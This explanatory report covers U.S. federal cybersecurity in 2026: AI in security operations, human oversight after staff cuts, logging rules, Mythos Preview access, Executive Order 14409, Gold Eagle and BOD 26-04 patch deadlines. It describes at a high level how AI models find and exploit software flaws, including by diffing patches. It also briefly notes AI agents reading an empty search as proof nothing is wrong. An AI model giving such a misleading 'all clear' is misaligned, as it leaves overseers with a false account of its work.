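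Older vendor studies pointed the same way. Microsoft's *Speed, Accuracy and Sentiment* reports that professionals gained speed and accuracy in an early randomized trial of the company's security assistant with 147 participants. Microsoft researchers Bono, Grana and Xu (2024) found in *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* that organizations using generative AI resolved incidents in 30 percent less time. A follow-up by Bono, Grana and colleagues (2025), *Generative AI in Live Operations*, linked the technology to fewer reopened incidents. The last two studies, both of live operations, warn that something else may explain the difference. An organization that buys a new AI tool may also be hiring analysts or replacing old equipment.

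### Human oversight after staff cuts

OMB said after the March meeting that it considers oversight by the analysts who check the AI critical, but those analysts have to be funded. In October, Rudolf Rojas, the Department of Agriculture security lead, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" after cuts. He wanted AI tools to "do the work, and then report back to us", according to Will.

Rojas, speaking about AI tasks in general, said an agent should have minimal privileges and should run on its own only where the agency has a good system for managing risk, has analyzed its networks and monitors them continuously. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, argued at the same event for keeping humans in the loop. He compared AI to a gun handed to a child, with the adult still responsible for what happens.

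The two positions are closer than they sound. OMB did not ask for a person to approve every step, and it saw an opportunity to "rethink and reconfigure" how agencies monitor their networks. Rojas did not propose letting agents act without limits. They differ mainly over what an agency should do when it lacks the staff for the oversight it would like. Less than four weeks after Rojas spoke, his department shut down farm payment systems because of a breach. Nothing public connects the breach with the department's use of AI, but an agency that is already short of staff has no one to spare when a breach happens.

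Requiring a person to approve everything can also lead to approvals without proper review. If one night analyst handles a third of the 110 flagged alerts in the earlier example, each gets 13 minutes instead of the half hour it needs. A tired analyst with more alerts waiting will tend to accept the AI's answer, as many did in Microsoft's trial. An agency therefore has to choose which decisions most need human review.

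The most cautious approach is to give the AI read-only access. The university's agent could search systems but not change them, so a bad investigation wasted time but did no other damage. An agency can go further and let the AI prepare an action for an analyst to approve, such as suspending the account that logged in from Lisbon. This works well if an analyst is on duty. If nobody is working overnight, the intruder keeps the account until someone approves the suspension.

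Analysts are only one source of delay. At an Army exercise in April 2026, Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, who leads Army Cyber Command, distinguished human speed, machine speed and "organizational speed", according to the U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026). If a department needs 80 minutes to get four officials to agree on a shutdown, an AI that cuts the investigation from ten minutes to two does not help much.

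An agency could also let the AI take a few reversible actions by itself. The people Thurner and colleagues interviewed were divided on this. One analyst considered automated responses too risky, while another thought delay was more dangerous, since an administrator can unlock a wrongly locked account the next day. For instance, the AI could suspend an ordinary account for 30 minutes and alert a person, who would then extend or lift the suspension. The AI would still need approval before suspending administrators' accounts or those that run public services.

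The base rate limits how widely an agency can use automatic suspension. If every alert led to a suspension, the tool with a 1 percent error rate would lock out about 100 innocent employees a day, and the one with a 0.1 percent rate about 10. The agency would do better to reserve automatic suspension for incidents with several signs that support each other, such as an impossible login followed by mail forwarding and a large download.

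The AI could also close alerts that it judges harmless and leave the rest to analysts. Microsoft's trial suggests that this saves the most time, but its mistakes are the hardest to see. The agency would have to recheck a sample of closed alerts, stage test attacks and keep some threat hunters looking for what the tool missed. With full automation, the AI both closes alerts and contains attacks, and staff read about its actions afterward. That is defensible when the attack is common and the response is reversible and causes little disruption, but much less so when the response is to shut down a payment system.

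A short-staffed agency should probably automate evidence gathering first, then brief and reversible containment, and the closing of alerts last. Automating the closing of alerts would save the most staff time, but the agency is less likely to notice when the AI wrongly closes an alert about a real intruder than when it wrongly locks out an employee, who will call the help desk within minutes.

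## The monitoring data that AI tools need

An AI agent can gather evidence only from records that an agency has kept. If the login service had not saved internet addresses, neither an agent nor an analyst could have noticed the impossible login from Lisbon. Federal agencies rely on two main kinds of records. Data from CDM's tools mostly describes the machines and accounts on a network, while security logs record what those machines and accounts do.

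### How CDM works

Homeland Security started CDM in 2012. Automated tools on an agency's network find the devices connected to it and the software on each one, and send the details to a collection point. Software there compares these details with what the agency expects, for example by checking whether a laptop's settings match a federal benchmark. The results go to the agency's dashboard, which alerts staff to urgent problems. CISA's federal dashboard queries all the agency dashboards, giving CISA and OMB a view across the civilian government, as GAO's *Network Monitoring Program Needs Further Guidance and Actions* (2025) explains.

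Besides devices, settings and known vulnerabilities, CDM covers users and their access rights, network security, and data protection. An AI tool sorting alerts could use this information to identify the account in Lisbon as an administrator's, or the machine it reached as one that holds personnel records. Without it, the tool would have no sound basis for rating the login's importance.

GAO reports that all 23 of the large civilian agencies it studies have signed CDM agreements, and OMB expects agencies to report at least 90 percent of government-furnished equipment through the program. But officials at 21 of the 23 told GAO that they had not fully put the program's network security and data protection parts into operation, and several said they were waiting for guidance from CISA.

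Data quality may be the bigger problem for AI. Sixteen agencies reported trouble with their hardware inventories, such as the same device appearing twice. Seven had to correct CDM's data by hand before using it in their FISMA reports, and three of those said they had to every time. Staff can fix errors before a report goes out, but an AI tool working overnight would use the data uncorrected, and might treat a familiar laptop as a new device because the inventory lists it under two names.

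Officials at 22 of the 23 agencies said CDM had reduced their exposure to attack, and officials at 14 said it had improved their response to incidents. These are users' opinions, and the agencies did not have to show how many intrusions CDM had stopped.

GAO made four recommendations, on guidance, data quality, CISA's access to agencies' tools, and cloud systems. All four were still open in May 2026, according to GAO. Homeland Security had argued that improving data is daily maintenance and does not suit milestones. A date for clearing the known duplicates would show whether the maintenance was working, even though new errors will keep appearing. In a later letter to the homeland security secretary, GAO again listed CDM as a program that several agencies had not fully adopted, Executive Gov reported.

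GAO has estimated CDM's cost at about $10 billion through 2031. The program's current budget is less clear. The administration's fiscal year 2027 request would cut CISA's total budget to $2.49 billion, a net reduction of more than $385 million, and take $69 million from its procurement account, according to AFCEA, an association for defense and security professionals. OMB (2026) lists a CDM line in that account, but the size of the cut does not show how much CDM would lose. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the request would also eliminate 867 positions at CISA. However, CISA has since been recruiting.

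### Why shared tools are a decision for the CISO

FedScoop did not report why Duffy linked shared services such as CDM to the authority of CISOs, but the way CDM works suggests a reason. Agencies may use their own tools if those meet the program's requirements, so someone at each agency has to choose which tools to use. Homeland Security pays for installation, but the agency pays to run and maintain the tools afterward, so a CISO who accepts a shared tool commits part of the agency's future budget. Fifteen of the 23 agencies told GAO that they had difficulty with those later costs.

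In return, the agency gets a group price and a contractor, called an integrator, to install and configure the tool. The agency's data also reaches the federal dashboard in a form that CISA can compare with other agencies' data. The main advantage for Duffy's AI pilots is that software built to read one agency's records should need less work to read the next agency's.

The agency gives up some control over timing and staffing. License renewals often fall at awkward points in the budget year. Twelve agencies complained of turnover among outside staff, including those at CISA and the integrators, and one found it a burden to keep training the integrator's new employees. The agency also exposes its weaknesses to OMB, which oversees agencies through the federal dashboard and influences their budgets. Finding all its neglected servers can make an agency look worse than one that misses many of its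 own.

A CISO with a better product may reasonably keep it, but CISA's analysts then need a way to search that product's data in an emergency. CISA built the Persistent Access Capability to provide this access for endpoint detection and response tools, which watch individual laptops and servers. By March 2025, five of the 23 agencies had fully joined and another five had partly joined. Homeland Security told GAO that CISA cannot make an agency join. Incomplete participation makes CISA's legal power to search agencies' systems without permission less useful, because its analysts may have to arrange access to an unfamiliar tool during an intrusion.

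### The 2021 logging rules

In August 2021, OMB's acting director, Shalanda Young, issued memo M-21-31 on security logs in response to the SolarWinds attack. The memo, *Improving the Federal Government's Investigative and Remediation Capabilities Related to Cybersecurity Incidents* (Young, 2021), listed dozens of kinds of events to record, from failed logins to changes in cloud settings. Agencies had to keep most of these logs for 12 months in active storage, where analysts can easily access them, and for another 18 months in cheaper "cold" storage. They could delete full copies of network traffic, which are enormous, after 72 hours.

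The memo ranked agencies from tier 0, "not effective", to tier 3, "advanced", and gave them two years to reach tier 3. GAO's *Federal Agencies Made Progress, but Need to Fully Implement Incident Response Requirements* (2023) reported that only three of the 23 large civilian agencies had done so by the August 2023 deadline. Three were at tier 1 and 17 were at tier 0. Agencies blamed technical difficulties and a lack of staff, among other things.

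Those results make the agencies' logging look worse than it was. An agency stayed at tier 0 if even one of its components was missing any of the most important logs, and Young had put a very long list of logs in that category. A department that kept excellent logs in nine bureaus and poor ones in the tenth got the same rating as a department that kept almost none.

Agencies still had logging gaps in May 2026, when 19 of them had open GAO recommendations on logging. They included Treasury, Transportation, Justice and Homeland Security, and all four disclosed breaches that autumn. There is no public evidence that missing logs slowed the investigations of those breaches.

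### What replaced them

On 22 May 2026, OMB director Russell Vought replaced the 2021 rules with memo M-26-14, *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (Vought, 2026). He wrote that keeping vast quantities of data "without clear utility" had been neither feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies. Each agency now writes its own logging plan, based on its mission and the threats it faces. The plan has to help the agency spot suspicious activity in real time and reconstruct an attack afterward.

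Some minimum requirements remain. Logs must be searchable for six months, meaning analysts and their tools can use them immediately, and retrievable for a year, meaning staff can take time to restore them from an archive. They must also let an investigator work out which account did something, where it connected from and what data it touched.

Vought set deadlines for reaching three levels of a new maturity model, counted from 20 August, the day CISA published its guidance. The percentages below are for "assets" (hardware and software) in a given system. The fourth column is the product of the second and third, assuming that an agency can't count logs from assets missing from its inventory.

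| Level and deadline | Assets in the inventory | Inventoried assets with logs | Lowest share of all assets with logs | How long logs must last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: 18 December 2026 | 70% | 50% | 35% | 6 months retrievable |
| 2: 16 February 2027 | 80% | 80% | 64% | 12 months retrievable |
| 3: 6 July 2027 | 90% | 90% | 81% | 3 months searchable, 12 retrievable |

An agency could therefore meet the December deadline even if an AI tool had no logs from almost two-thirds of the agency's assets. The memo is also inconsistent about retention. The minimum requirements include six months of searchable logs, but the advanced level (level 3), which is the highest that agencies have to reach, requires only three months, so an agency could reach that level without meeting the minimum requirements.

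Nick Leiserson, a former ONCD official now at the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, said in CyberScoop's *White House charts new course for federal agencies and cybersecurity logging* (2026) that withdrawing the old rules before CISA had written its guidance would give agencies a reason not to budget for logging for six months or more. Almost seven months separate the end of the old rules from the first new deadline, and November's breaches fell in between. It isn't clear that any agency kept fewer logs as a result. John Harmon, a vice president at Elastic, praised the memo's flexibility and focus on real-time detection, though Elastic sells software for searching logs.

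CISA wrote its guidance, the *Logging Reference Architecture*, in coordination with OMB and Duffy's CISO Council. Edwards (2026) reports in *CISA Issues Logging Reference Architecture* that the guidance came with checklists and a template for the agency plans, which were due on 18 November. OMB and CISA do not appear to have said how many agencies met that deadline.

CISA advises agencies not to let their SIEM hold the only lasting copy of an event. A SIEM may trim or rearrange records as they arrive, and an investigator may later need the part it dropped. In passages quoted in Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* (2026), CISA also tells agencies to treat an AI model's output as derived data and to preserve its link to the original record. An analyst who doubts an AI's summary can then check what the computer recorded. CISA also wants people to review actions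 with serious operational, legal or privacy consequences.

### Keeping fewer logs

Cost is the most obvious reason to keep fewer logs. GovCIO Media's *OMB Shifts Federal Cyber Logging Rules to Risk-Based Security* reports that many federal security leaders considered the 2021 rules expensive and hard to carry out. An agency that produces one terabyte of logs a day would eventually hold about 913 terabytes under the old rules, 365 of them in active storage. Under the new minimum it would hold 365 terabytes, about 183 of them searchable. Its total storage would fall by 60 percent and its active storage, the expensive part, by half, even if it kept recording the same events.

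The argument about noise is weaker. A stored record distracts people only if a rule turns it into an alert, so an agency can often reduce noise by fixing its rules while keeping the data. More data makes searches slower, and Federal News Network noted that agencies needed new tools, some using AI, to make sense of what they had collected. But AI also makes old logs more valuable, because it can search records that no analyst would have time to read.

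The argument against the 2026 rules is that nobody knows which records will matter until after a breach. The SolarWinds attack, for example, took nine months to discover. Under the 2021 rules, an agency could have immediately searched logs going back to the first day of the attack. Under the 2026 minimum, staff would have had to restore the first three months from an archive. If discovery had taken 14 months, the 2026 minimum would have let an agency delete the first two months of evidence, while the 2021 rules would still have required a copy in cold storage. Under the 2026 rules, agencies would also have had to recognize in advance that their network-management software was a serious risk.

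The change is probably sensible, because a one-year rule that agencies follow preserves more evidence than a 30-month rule that most of them don't. But a single minimum for every kind of log lets agencies delete records of logins and changes to access rights after a year, even though these take up little space and remain useful for much longer. An agency could keep those records for 30 months and still save most of the money by deleting bulkier ones sooner. Vought allows this and has asked CISA to recommend ways of going beyond the minimum, but he does not require it.

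### One stolen account at three departments

Suppose a contractor maintains software for three departments and signs in to each with the same work email address. An intruder steals the contractor's login details and, early on a Sunday morning, logs in from a rented server to the first department at 1:10, the second at 1:25 and the third at 1:50. Contractors often work odd hours, so each department's AI tool gives its own alert a low score, although anyone who saw all three logins would suspend the account.

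With a central store, the departments continuously copy their logs to one place. A single query groups recent logins by account and finds the match within seconds of the second login. Analysts can also look for patterns that nobody anticipated, and developers can train a model on all the data. However, moving and storing everything costs money, and the law may restrict who can hold some of it. An intruder who breaks into the store gets all three departments' records. CISA warns that a central design can also introduce delays, strip out context and create "a fragile chokepoint".

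In federated analysis, each department keeps its own logs and CISA sends it questions about them. Every 15 minutes, CISA might ask which accounts have just logged in from an address they had never used. Software at each department translates the question into the local query language, runs it, and returns a short list of accounts, addresses and times. A program at CISA then compares the lists. If it runs on the quarter hour, it finds the contractor on two of them at 1:30, 20 minutes before the intruder reaches the third department. The federal dashboard already queries agencies this way, though mainly about the condition of their machines and accounts.

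CISA could also send the same scoring model to all three departments, and each would run it on its own logs and return only the scores. To improve the model, each department could train a copy on its own data and send back the adjustments, which CISA would combine. This keeps the raw logs inside each department, but it is harder to check than a query because a department with bad data would send bad adjustments that are difficult to spot.

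Federated analysis works only if the departments' records match. If one department lists the contractor under an employee number instead of an email address, the program won't recognize the account. If another records local time without a time zone, the logins may appear hours apart. Vought requires timestamps to be accurate and consistent but doesn't specify their format, which Young had defined down to the millisecond and the time zone. The program also has to distinguish a department that found nothing from one that failed to answer, because AI agents have a record of treating an empty search as a sign that nothing is wrong.

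OMB concluded after its March meeting that AI in government could not depend on central data alone. Vought's memo lets an agency store its logs in several places if its main SOC can readily use them, but it deals with logs inside one agency. Agencies must give logs to CISA and the FBI on request only when there is a known or suspected compromise, and they must follow CISA and the FBI's timetable "to the greatest extent practicable". Young's version did not require a known or suspected compromise, and it let CISA and the FBI set timetables that could require access in near real time. At 1:30 on that Sunday nobody suspects a compromise yet, so CISA would need the departments to have agreed to its regular query in advance.

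Neither design can find a login that nobody recorded. Suppose the intruder uses the account on one randomly chosen machine in each department, and only that machine's own logs would show it. CISA needs logs from at least two of the three machines to see a pattern. If each department has logs from 35 percent of its machines, the minimum for level 1, the chance of having them is about 28 percent. At 81 percent, the figure for level 3, the chance is about 91 percent.

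A department can do much better than these figures by starting with its login service, because it records every account's logins, whichever machine the intruder uses next. Those records are also small enough to copy to a central store at little cost. The three departments could send CISA the login records of contractors and administrators, and keep everything else on their own systems for federated queries.

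## Using AI to find software flaws, and the rush to patch them

Logs can reveal an intruder already inside a network, but fixing the flaw first would keep the intruder out. In September 2025, Duffy mentioned finding vulnerabilities at scale as one way to use AI for defense. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding vulnerabilities that the company withheld it from the public. Agencies immediately wanted access, but most would then have had the harder problem of deciding what to do with a much longer list of flaws.

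### From a suspicious line of code to a patch

Suppose a department runs a website where people track their benefit claims. Each claim has a number, and the site shows whichever claim the visitor requests. Visitors have to log in, but the programmer forgot to make the site check that the claim is theirs, so anyone with an account can read other people's claims.

A scanner that compares the department's software with a list of known flaws would miss this one, because the department wrote the code itself and nobody has reported the mistake. A frontier model can read the code more like a human reviewer. It works out what each part should do, looks for places where the program relies on input that a visitor controls, and finds that this page never checks the claim against the account.

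So far the flaw is only suspected, since another part of the program might make the check. To confirm it, the model needs an isolated copy of the site filled with invented data. There it creates accounts for two fictional claimants and tries to open one's file from the other's account. If the file opens, the flaw is real and the developers have a demonstration they can repeat. Without this step, they would get a long list of possible flaws, and picking out the real ones could take up the time the model was supposed to save.

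The model then proposes a change, perhaps two lines that check whether the visitor owns the claim, and repeats the demonstration, which should now fail. It also has to run the site's ordinary tests, because the department's caseworkers open other people's claims all day and a careless fix would lock them out. Someone who knows the system should review the change too, because tests cover only what somebody thought to test. The public is no safer until the department installs the new version.

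An attacker can use a model for the first two steps and skip the rest, since an attacker doesn't need to make sure caseworkers can still do their jobs. Patches can also help attackers find flaws. When a company releases a patch for a widely used product, anyone can compare the new version with the old one, and a capable model can quickly identify the flaw in the old version. Attackers can then exploit that flaw on any machine without the patch. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), a directive on patching, warns that attackers' use of AI may narrow the time between the release of a patch and exploitation of the flaw.

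Defenders have advantages too. They can give a model the source code of their own systems, which outsiders often lack. If the maker fixes a flaw before anyone exploits it, the flaw is gone from every updated copy. But a fix protects people only once they install the update. Sabin (2026) reports in *Future of Cybersecurity* that Kevin Mandia, founder of the security company Mandiant, expects "a near-term window where offense is uniquely advantaged".

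### How well the models perform

Mythos Preview's best-known discovery is a flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers have a reputation for checking their code closely. Claw Times, which compiles other outlets' reporting, says the flaw was 27 years old. It also cites documentation for Claude Opus 4.7, a model released later in April, in which Anthropic acknowledged that Mythos had scored higher "on every relevant evaluation".

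The model's discovery of a 27-year-old flaw is good evidence that it can find flaws skilled people have missed. An agency cannot tell from this how many flaws the model misses or how many of its reports are false. The July reports of CISA's trial don't settle these questions either.

More detailed figures are available for a rival model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5. According to Sabin's summary of OpenAI's own tests from April 2026, the model completed 96.3 percent of a set of exercises in breaking into deliberately flawed systems, up from 88.2 percent for its predecessor. It found 93.1 percent of the vulnerabilities in another test. In a longer and more realistic evaluation, it completed 14 of the 15 tasks that make up a full attack.

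The 93.1 percent does not measure the share of an agency's own flaws that the model would find. OpenAI's evaluators told the model the general problem and withheld the details of the specific flaw. A department with a million lines of old code doesn't know whether there is a problem, let alone what kind. The exercises also took place in controlled environments, which are tidier than real networks.

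OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 was weakest at deciding which flaws were worth pursuing and at turning a crash into a reliable attack. Difficulty choosing flaws matters a great deal to an agency that has more of them than its staff can fix. Difficulty building attacks matters less, because defenders want the flaw fixed either way. Newer models have overtaken GPT-5.5 and are far more capable than the tools that gave CISA lukewarm results in its 2024 pilot, so these figures are best treated as a minimum.

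### How agencies got access to Mythos

The government had made access to Anthropic's models difficult before Mythos existed. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for "all lawful purposes", but the company refused to allow their use in autonomous lethal weapons or the surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon then labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to remove the company's tools from their networks within six months, according to Nextgov/FCW's *OMB’s examination of Mythos is ‘not giving access to anything to agencies’*.

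The dispute went to court. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* reports that while the case continued, Anthropic could not take Pentagon contracts but could do business with the rest of the government. That is hard to reconcile with an order to every agency to drop the company's products, and a CIO could reasonably have wondered which applied.

In April, Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to selected organizations, through a program called Project Glasswing. In the middle of the month, Barbaccia, then federal CIO, emailed people who had asked about it. He wrote that officials were working with AI companies and the intelligence community on safeguards "before potentially releasing a modified version of the model to agencies", and that he expected more information in the coming weeks. Bloomberg reported that the White House was working to give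 agencies access. The next day, an OMB spokesperson told Nextgov/FCW that "OMB is not giving access to anything to agencies" and that it had no policy process on the subject.

Both statements can be true, since Barbaccia had promised only to look into it. But he worked at OMB, so agencies heard within days that OMB was preparing for the model and that it had no process for doing so.

By late April, an agency's access to Mythos depended on whether it had made its own arrangements. The National Security Agency (NSA) and the Commerce Department's AI testing institute had the model, but CISA did not. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which had declared Anthropic a risk. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Anthropic had briefed CISA on what the model could do, and that the administration had spent a year reducing CISA's capacity. It was unclear whether the turmoil there had slowed CISA's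 request for access.

The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* says White House officials objected to the expansion, which would have brought the number of organizations with access to about 120, citing security and computing power. At the same time, officials were exploring an executive order to bring Anthropic back into federal use.

Washington Technology's *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (2026) reports that Anthropic briefed federal CIOs in early May because neither ONCD nor anyone else in the executive branch had given them guidance. Several senior ONCD officials, including the head of policy, were planning to leave. The briefings were probably useful, since Anthropic knew the model better than any official. But a company that hopes to sell a product is a poor substitute for an office that can tell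 agencies which systems to scan first and when not to use the model.

In June, senior officials discussed making CISA the center for Mythos scans across the civilian government. According to Kelley, CISA would search agencies' networks for flaws, including those visible from the internet. This would suit Duffy's aim of choosing uses centrally and spare each agency from negotiating with Anthropic and learning to run the model.

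CISA had full access to Mythos Preview by the middle of the month. Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026) relies on two anonymous sources, one of them a US official, who said ONCD had not yet set clear parameters for using the model. Earlier that month, just before the report, the government had used export controls to block two successor models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic has since released later versions of both.

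The trial that became public in July was narrower than the June proposal. CISA's team was examining the source code of government software, not scanning every agency's network. As of December 2026, reports of that trial appear to be the latest public account of a civilian agency using Mythos to defend federal systems. OMB doesn't appear to have published a list of agencies with access, or any rules for using the model.

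### Rival models

OpenAI took advantage of the confusion. In April it was offering GPT-5.4-Cyber, a competing product, to federal, state and foreign governments, Sabin reports. Through a program called Trusted Access for Cyber, OpenAI may also offer vetted defenders a version of its models with fewer restrictions. Restrictions that stop a model from discussing attacks can also stop it from helping a defender confirm a flaw.

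A civilian agency could copy U.S. Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, which is building systems that let it swap one company's model for another. Brig. Gen. Reid Novotny, its chief AI officer, said he was "zero percent concerned about politics". Switching takes work, since staff must test each new model and adjust the software around it, but the events of 2026 are a good reason to do that work. Within four months, agencies went from having to remove Anthropic's models to asking for them, and a department that had built its scanning around one company would have had to stop and restart.

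Two models may also find different flaws. An agency could run both on the same code for a month and count the confirmed flaws that each found and the other missed. If the second model adds few, the agency can stop using it but keep the contract ready in case it loses access to the first.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 turned these improvised arrangements into assignments with deadlines. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reported a week earlier that he had postponed signing it. The White House instructed CISA to expand AI-enabled defensive tools and issue directives that would speed up the defense of civilian systems. CISA was also to make tools easier to get for state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, which can rarely afford specialists.

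Another part of the order created a clearinghouse for software flaws, which would divide up the scanning, confirm that each reported flaw is real, decide which ones need fixing first and help distribute the patches. Without it, a bank, a power company and a federal agency might all scan the same free software component and find the same flaw. Its volunteer maintainers would get three reports in different formats, perhaps with three incompatible fixes, while another component went unscanned.

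The order put the Treasury in charge of forming the clearinghouse, in consultation with ONCD, the NSA and CISA. Axios described the arrangement in the draft as a shift away from CISA's central role in identifying and warning about exploitable flaws.

The order also called for a voluntary framework for early government access to models. A developer could ask whether a model under development was powerful enough to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA would decide, using classified tests. The developer could then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, and help the government choose those partners. The order rules out using this section to require a license for new models.

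A 30-day head start gives agencies useful time to find flaws but little time to fix them. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* quotes CISA officials citing Verizon's finding that organizations took a median of 43 days to fully fix flaws that attackers were known to be using. If agencies worked at that pace, many of the flaws they found would still be unfixed when the next group received the model. That group would be vetted partners, so agencies might have longer before attackers got anything comparable.

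The table compares what the order required with what the government is known to have done.

| Task | Deadline | Known result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Directives to speed up civilian cyber defense | 2 July | CISA issued directive 26-04 on 10 June |
| Wider programs for AI defensive tools, and easier access to them | 2 July | CISA itself had Mythos Preview by mid-June; no directive giving other agencies access appears to be public |
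| AI cybersecurity clearinghouse | 2 July | The White House launched Gold Eagle on 14 July |
| Classified tests and voluntary framework for early access | 1 August | No announcement of either appears to be public |

The schedule was flawed because CISA had to make covered frontier models easier to get by 2 July, but the officials who had to define that term had until 1 August.

### Gold Eagle

The White House (2026) announced the clearinghouse under the name Gold Eagle and promised to receive and patch vulnerabilities "at a speed and scale never seen before", using existing authorities and resources. It said Gold Eagle had already begun collecting and ranking flaws from across industries and coordinating checks on them. The announcement does not include the number of flaws received or fixed.

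Gold Eagle mainly coordinates work on vulnerabilities and cannot force companies to fix them. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) adds that the administration had not specified which agency would run it day to day, how it would protect sensitive data or how it would work with CISA's existing programs.

The question about data is the most serious, because a central list of confirmed, unpatched flaws would be one of the most valuable things a foreign intelligence service could steal. Companies may also worry about who reads their reports. The Treasury had to consult the NSA in forming the clearinghouse, and intelligence agencies can use such flaws to break into foreign networks. A published rule that every flaw goes to the software's maker within a few days, without exception, would probably bring in more reports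 than any promise of speed.

*AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts considered the government's promises overblown but thought Gold Eagle could help organizations decide what to patch first. That is the help overloaded agencies most need. CISA had already ranked flaws for the civilian agencies a month before Gold Eagle began.

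### Four questions and sixteen cases

Before June 2026, a civilian agency's most urgent patching duties came from CISA's known exploited vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog, a list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. CISA set up the catalog in 2021 under an earlier directive. Nearly every new entry had a three-week deadline, which CISA rarely shortened, according to The Record. Agencies had to report their progress, but SecurityWeek notes that the directive did not penalize those that missed the deadlines.

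That system treated a flaw in a public website much like the same flaw in a machine locked in a basement. Binding operational directive 26-04, which CISA issued eight days after the executive order, sets the deadline by four questions instead:

- Can outsiders reach the machine over the internet or another public network?
- Is the flaw in the KEV catalog?
- Can an attacker reliably automate every step of using it?
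- Does the attacker gain total control of the machine, or only partial control?

CISA publishes answers to the last three questions for every flaw with a CVE number, the standard identifier for publicly known vulnerabilities. Each agency has to answer the first itself, which can be hard because many have faulty hardware inventories. An agency that has lost track of a server can't tell whether that server faces the internet.

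Four questions with two possible answers each produce 16 cases. CERT/CC, a vulnerability research center at Carnegie Mellon University, lists the deadline for each case in *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*. In the table below, "listed" means the flaw is in the KEV catalog, and "triage" means the agency must also investigate whether someone has already broken into the machine.

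| Machine and flaw | Not listed, partial control | Not listed, total control | Listed, partial control | Listed, total control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not exposed, can't be automated | Next major upgrade | Next major upgrade | 14 days | 14 days |
| Not exposed, can be automated | 60 days | 60 days | 14 days | 3 days and triage |
| Exposed, can't be automated | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days and triage |
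| Exposed, can be automated | 14 days | 3 days | 3 days | 3 days and triage |

Published summaries of the three-day rule disagree. Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026), from a company that sells scanning tools, says agencies have three days to patch every listed flaw that allows total control, regardless of its other attributes. Under the table, they have 14 days to patch such a flaw if the machine is not exposed and attackers can't automate the attack. In AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies*, Chris Butera, the acting head of CISA's cybersecurity division, said that a flaw with three or more of the four attributes needs a patch within three days, which matches the table.

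Five of the 16 cases meet that test. Six have a 14-day deadline, three have 60 days, and two can wait until the machine's next scheduled upgrade or rebuild. Whether a flaw is in the KEV catalog still matters more than any other answer, since a listed flaw never gets longer than 14 days.

The directive's 60-day deadline is doubtful for an unlisted flaw that allows total control and can be exploited automatically, on a machine that outsiders can't reach. The deadline is reasonable if attackers stay outside, but an intruder who gets in with a stolen password can direct AI agents at the machines behind the firewall, and such attacks can take hours. An agency with many machines like this should probably fix the ones that hold personal data sooner than the directive requires.

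The directive also has a gap for the flaws that AI is best at finding, because it relies on CVE numbers, which normally go to flaws in products that many organizations use. The missing check on the benefits website would probably never get a CVE number, so CISA would publish no answers about it and the department would have to judge its urgency alone. The same may be true of some flaws that Mythos found in government software.

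### One flaw in a web server

In late October 2026, attackers were exploiting flaws in PHP, a programming language used by many websites. DiMolfetta's *Federal agencies have until Thursday to fix website security flaws* (2026) reported that the flaws could let attackers take control of government web servers without a password, though it was unclear how many attacks had succeeded. Federal News Network's *CISA gives agencies days to patch critical PHP bugs* (2026) reported on Tuesday 27 October that agencies had until that Thursday to install the patches.

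A department might have one public web server with a flaw of this kind. The server is exposed, and the flaw is listed and allows total control. Those three answers are enough for the shortest deadline, whatever the answer about automation. The department has three days to install the patch and must investigate whether anyone has already got in.

If the department disconnects the server from the internet on the first afternoon, so that only its own staff can reach it, the answer to the first question becomes "no". The deadline then moves from three days to 14 if attackers can't automate the attack. If they can, it stays at three days, because the other three attributes remain.

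Disconnecting a system extends the deadline most when the flaw is not yet in the catalog. If an attack using the flaw can be automated and gives total control, the deadline moves from three days to 60. It would return to three days as soon as CISA listed the flaw, so a department that plans around the 60 days takes a risk.

Read literally, the table removes the duty to look for an intruder when the deadline moves to 14 days for the flaw that can't be exploited automatically. This is odd, because the server was on the internet while attackers were using the flaw. A careful department would investigate anyway, since disconnecting the server closes the way in but does nothing about an intruder who got in the day before and moved to another machine.

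CISA also recommends a tight schedule for the investigation, according to the law blog Inside Privacy, starting when the agency adds the flaw to the catalog. If that happens at 4 p.m. on a Friday, by 6 p.m. the department should have determined whether the flaw needs triage, called in the response team and set up a way to communicate that doesn't rely on systems the intruder may control. By Saturday afternoon it should have copied the server's memory and other evidence, installed the patch and begun containing the affected systems. Staff should then look for signs of stolen data or hidden ways back in, and write a report by Monday afternoon.

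InfusionPoints' *CISA BOD 26-04* notes that the directive counts calendar days, so weekends are included. Administrators have to copy a system's memory before installing any patch that requires a restart. An administrator who patches first to meet the deadline may destroy the only proof of a break-in.

### The same deadline for cloud services

Agencies keep much of their data on machines owned by cloud companies, which the directive binds only if a contract requires it. Six days after the directive came out, FedRAMP, the program that certifies cloud services for federal use, closed most of that gap by making its new rules on finding and fixing flaws compulsory from 7 December 2026 (FedRAMP, 2026). Agencies must meet CISA's deadlines by the same date.

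FedRAMP had planned to wait until June 2027, with a grace period to the start of 2028. It now gives companies until 7 March 2027 to comply under a corrective plan that every customer agency will be told about, and will revoke the certification of any company that still doesn't comply. Most certified companies had been relying on monthly scans, which are no longer enough because a flaw with a three-day deadline could appear and cause damage between scans.

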